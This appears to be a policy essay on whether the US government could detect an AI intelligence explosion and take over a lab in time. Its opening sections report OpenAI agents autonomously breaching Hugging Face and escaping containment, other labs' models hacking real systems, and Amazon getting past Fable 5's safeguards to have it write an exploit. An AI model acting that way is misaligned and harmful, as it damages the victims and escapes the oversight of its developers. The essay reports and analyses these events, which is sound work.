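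Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

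Law enforcement therefore knew about an attack by 16 July, but not that a leading lab's models had carried it out. OpenAI couldn't have told officials that before 20 July, because it didn't know. Its public statement mentions no contact with the government. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. Officials may have had a private warning a day or so before the announcement, or they may have found out along with everyone else.

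The initial announcement was also misleading. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, but a week later it clarified that the second model was an internal-only research prototype it had never intended to release. Testing before release would therefore never have covered this prototype, which OpenAI's technical report in August identified as the main driver of the attack.

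Reporting laws may not have done much better. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, though another clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Even if the breach qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering it to report it. That deadline fell on about 4 August, when the breach had already been in the news for two weeks.

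In one respect, a lab could notice an intelligence explosion more easily than OpenAI could notice its agents attacking another company. OpenAI wasn't expecting the attack, whereas a lab's managers would probably be watching the pace of their research closely. But they might not tell the government what they noticed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Officials' best source in July was a victim who called the police, and an intelligence explosion needn't have a victim.

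### Washington's response

Aschenbrenner expected that if a model hacked critical systems by itself, it would help push Washington towards The Project. The Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this, though Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

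Officials mostly responded by asking questions. Members of a Senate subcommittee sent letters to Sam Altman, which Law360 covered in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

On 29 September, Trump gathered AI executives to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Basu reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent boards. It doesn't provide for government review. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it only "a start". If the evaluators do their job, someone outside a lab's management might well notice an acceleration, but the accord gives officials no right to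 be told.

The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting, may do more. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", but they didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a lab that reported late.

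This system would have been useful in July, when OpenAI could have used it as soon as it knew. It would be less useful in an intelligence explosion, because every AI system might be working as the lab intended. Unless Michael's team asks labs to report how much AI is speeding up their research, a company could comply fully without mentioning the speedup.

### What intelligence agencies may collect

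Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the director of national intelligence, but American law makes it difficult for his agencies to find out what the labs won't tell them. Executive Order 12333, which has set the basic rules for US intelligence since 1981, generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person". Agencies such as the CIA and NSA may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about such a company's domestic activities. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, but forbids it to target American companies or anyone inside the United States, so the NSA can't use it to tap OpenAI's servers to see how fast its research is going.

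Agencies may read public information and accept what a company agrees to give them. The FBI can investigate crimes and foreign spying at a lab, as it did in the OpenAI case in October, and might learn a lot about the lab's research. American agencies could also learn about a lab while spying on someone else. If Chinese officials discussed what they had stolen from Anthropic, the NSA might overhear them, although privacy rules limit how it may keep and share information about American companies.

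Senior officials have expected very powerful AI for some time without relying on testers or reporting rules. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. He also said that the Defense Department hadn't funded this technology, unlike earlier revolutionary ones. A department can demand progress reports on research it funds, but Buchanan's successors have to ask AI labs for them. They may correctly predict the decade in which such systems arrive and still not know that a particular lab's research accelerated sharply last month.

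## Whether a government could take control in time

The US government can restrict a lab far more easily than it can take one over. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models within hours. It has never directed a leading lab's development work, and nobody knows whether the courts would let it.

### How Washington shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government hadn't objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government testers had helped to attack the model's safeguards before the release.

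Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon told Anthropic, but the White House seems to have found out almost by accident. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call about something else. Officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) says it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, so the tip may have been less accidental than it looks.

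On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone in the world.

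Getting the models back took longer. Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

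Little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown, which is very fast for a government. But the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved. Amazon could also test Fable 5 only because Anthropic was selling it, so Jassy would have had nothing to report if the lab had used the model only internally.

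Officials may also have picked the wrong target. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. A government that acts on a tip within a day will sometimes be wrong, and it may have to accept such mistakes to stop an intelligence explosion.

The shutdown might have made the next dangerous model harder to notice, because a lab that expects trouble whenever it releases a model has one more reason not to release it. In *AI #173*, written while Fable 5 was offline, Zvi discussed what would happen if labs could no longer release their models and superintelligence stayed inside the labs.

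### What export controls can reach

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

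The law seems strongest for model weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But customers never receive the weights. They send a question to the company's servers and get an answer back, and Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it is far from clear that this is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the controls already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

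A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress had already asked Lutnick for his legal and factual grounds. The head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Courts could still strike down an order like this, and Congress could narrow the power or give it a firmer legal basis, but neither is likely to act within a day.

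The Commerce Department could probably use export controls to bar a lab's foreign researchers from handling the weights of an internal-only model. This is the legally stronger use of export controls, and also the more relevant one to an intelligence explosion. It would hurt the lab, because labs employ many foreigners, but their American colleagues could continue the work. Losing the foreign researchers would also matter less as AI took over the research. Export controls would therefore only restrict the lab, and they would leave considerable gaps if the danger is what a lab does with its own model.

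### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its position as a large customer to tell Anthropic what to do, and mostly failed.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026) that Anthropic's defence contract, first agreed under President Biden, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. He said the Trump administration renewed these limits in 2025, in a deal worth up to $200 million, and then decided they were unacceptable.

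Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, taken from the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until the 27th to agree, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American business. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

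Hegseth had threatened to ban defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which Ball thought would have been equivalent to sanctions. The actual order only stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful in August, but a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

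Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept its terms and continued developing models as before. In the spring it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so a $200 million contract gave the Pentagon little leverage over it. A lab with less private money might well have given in. The Pentagon could also turn to a rival, and it soon reached an agreement with OpenAI that relied on technical safeguards rather than Anthropic's contractual limits. Such pressure can change who supplies the military, but it does not restrict AI development or give the government control of a lab.

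### Powers that might amount to a takeover

The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a state project could train a leading model. This would be a takeover without literal nationalisation, much as Aschenbrenner imagines. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act's wording seems to allow this, but that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

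A president who seized a lab without authority from Congress could be stopped in court, as Harry Truman was. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge ruled against him within about three weeks, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 2 June because Congress hadn't given him the power. A court might be more lenient if a president relied on the Defense Production Act, or if the judges believed that superintelligence was months away. But a lab that wanted to resist would still have a good case.

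Equity stakes are the gentlest route to government control. In early June Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026)). The Financial Times then reported that Sam Altman had floated the idea of leading labs each giving the public 5 per cent (Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026)). A 5 per cent shareholder can't direct a company's research. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. His plan could amount to a takeover if the shares carried votes, but Congress would have to pass it.

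Other governments have fewer options. The European Union can restrict a model in its own market or have it withdrawn, and Britain could pass a law to do the same. Neither can take over a lab whose managers, servers and weights are in the United States. Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but owned by an American company.

### What a delay costs

The progress a government misses equals the length of its delay multiplied by how many times faster than normal research is going. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, a government would miss ten days of ordinary progress for each day of delay. The table also shows a case in which research goes only twice as fast.

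| Delay | Example | Progress missed at twice the speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | From Fable 5's launch to its shutdown | 6 days | 1 month |
| 120 days | The Super Intelligence Force's deadline for settling how to handle AI | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 28 months | From Einstein's letter to the full atomic bomb effort | 4.7 years | 23 years |

A month is tolerable, but 3.3 years would be about a third of the whole explosion. Restricting sales wouldn't necessarily stop the lab's research. Fable 5's controls lasted 18 days, and in that time a lab doing research ten times faster could make six months of progress.

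These figures assume that officials start from nothing when the explosion begins, but they may start earlier. US officials had been worrying about Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026. If a programme as slow as the atomic bomb programme had begun with the shutdown in June, it would be fully under way in October 2028, around the time Aschenbrenner expects the explosion. I think the best defence of his forecast is that even a very slow government can take control in time if it starts early enough.

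But the government has to spend the time preparing for a takeover, by securing data centres, vetting researchers and getting money from Congress. After June it concentrated on testing instead. OpenAI had to give it a preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. There may also be less time than Aschenbrenner's original dates imply. If he is right that 2027 could bring three years of progress, a 120-day delay next year would equal a full year's worth of progress.

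### Could officials run a lab?

Sceptics such as the economist Tyler Cowen stress the limits of state power. One obvious limit is that the government can seize a lab's data centre but can't make its researchers work well, or at all. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem when it dismissed Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave.

Early in an intelligence explosion, the government would still depend on a few hundred staff who might not cooperate. Later, when AI does the research, officials would probably need only the weights, the chips and enough people to operate them, and most of the staff could resign without stopping the work. But the chief executive could also manage without those staff, and by then might be powerful enough to resist. The government would have to act after the staff had stopped being essential and before the company had become too strong, and it isn't obvious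 that such a moment would exist.

Officials would also have to judge whether the automated researchers were doing what they were asked, and without the lab's experts, they might end up asking the AI.

### Would they want to?

Governments never ran a Manhattan Project for most of the technologies their militaries depend on. Private companies mostly produce the electricity, steel and computing, and the government buys from them. It keeps secret only the last steps of turning them into military applications, since knowing how to generate electricity doesn't tell anyone how to build a stealth bomber. If AI is a general input of this sort, officials could buy it from the labs and keep their own applications secret.

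This argument is good for the AI of 2024, which needed a lot of extra work before it had any military use, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, which could do that work itself. An adversary who stole the weights might get a system that could design weapons for them. Governments could also control one step in making nuclear weapons, the enrichment of uranium, and the enormous data centres that train leading models may give them a similar point of control over AI.

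Whether a government could take control in time depends largely on whether AI automates ordinary jobs or AI research first. If AI took over many ordinary jobs years before it could do AI research, officials would have a reason to act and time to gain control of the chips. If research came first, officials might not become alarmed until the knowledge and the chips had spread too widely to contain. Developments in 2026 look closer to the second case, since AI was writing much of the labs' code while most other work had changed far less.

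People also disagree about whether a takeover would be desirable. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes, because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His case is strongest when competing companies have time to discover what works, and an intelligence explosion that ends within a year might not give them much.

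In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to nationalise the labs because he thinks a few oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction. He would use the Defense Production Act and pay the owners nothing. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so taking the labs without payment would probably fail in court. Paying for Anthropic alone at its spring valuation would cost nearly a trillion dollars, which only Congress could provide.

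President Trump's statements on AI have been inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A president who changes his mind this often might support a takeover after a sufficiently frightening event, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid would suggest, but he might also drop the idea a month later.

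Stephen Witt has given Aschenbrenner credit for predicting Chinese espionage, but it is too early to judge The Project conclusively. The takeover has barely started. The government has blocked a product, blacklisted a supplier and talked about buying shares, but more actions like these wouldn't prove Aschenbrenner right. For his prediction to come true, the leading researchers would have to be working under state direction, in a secure location, by about the end of 2028.
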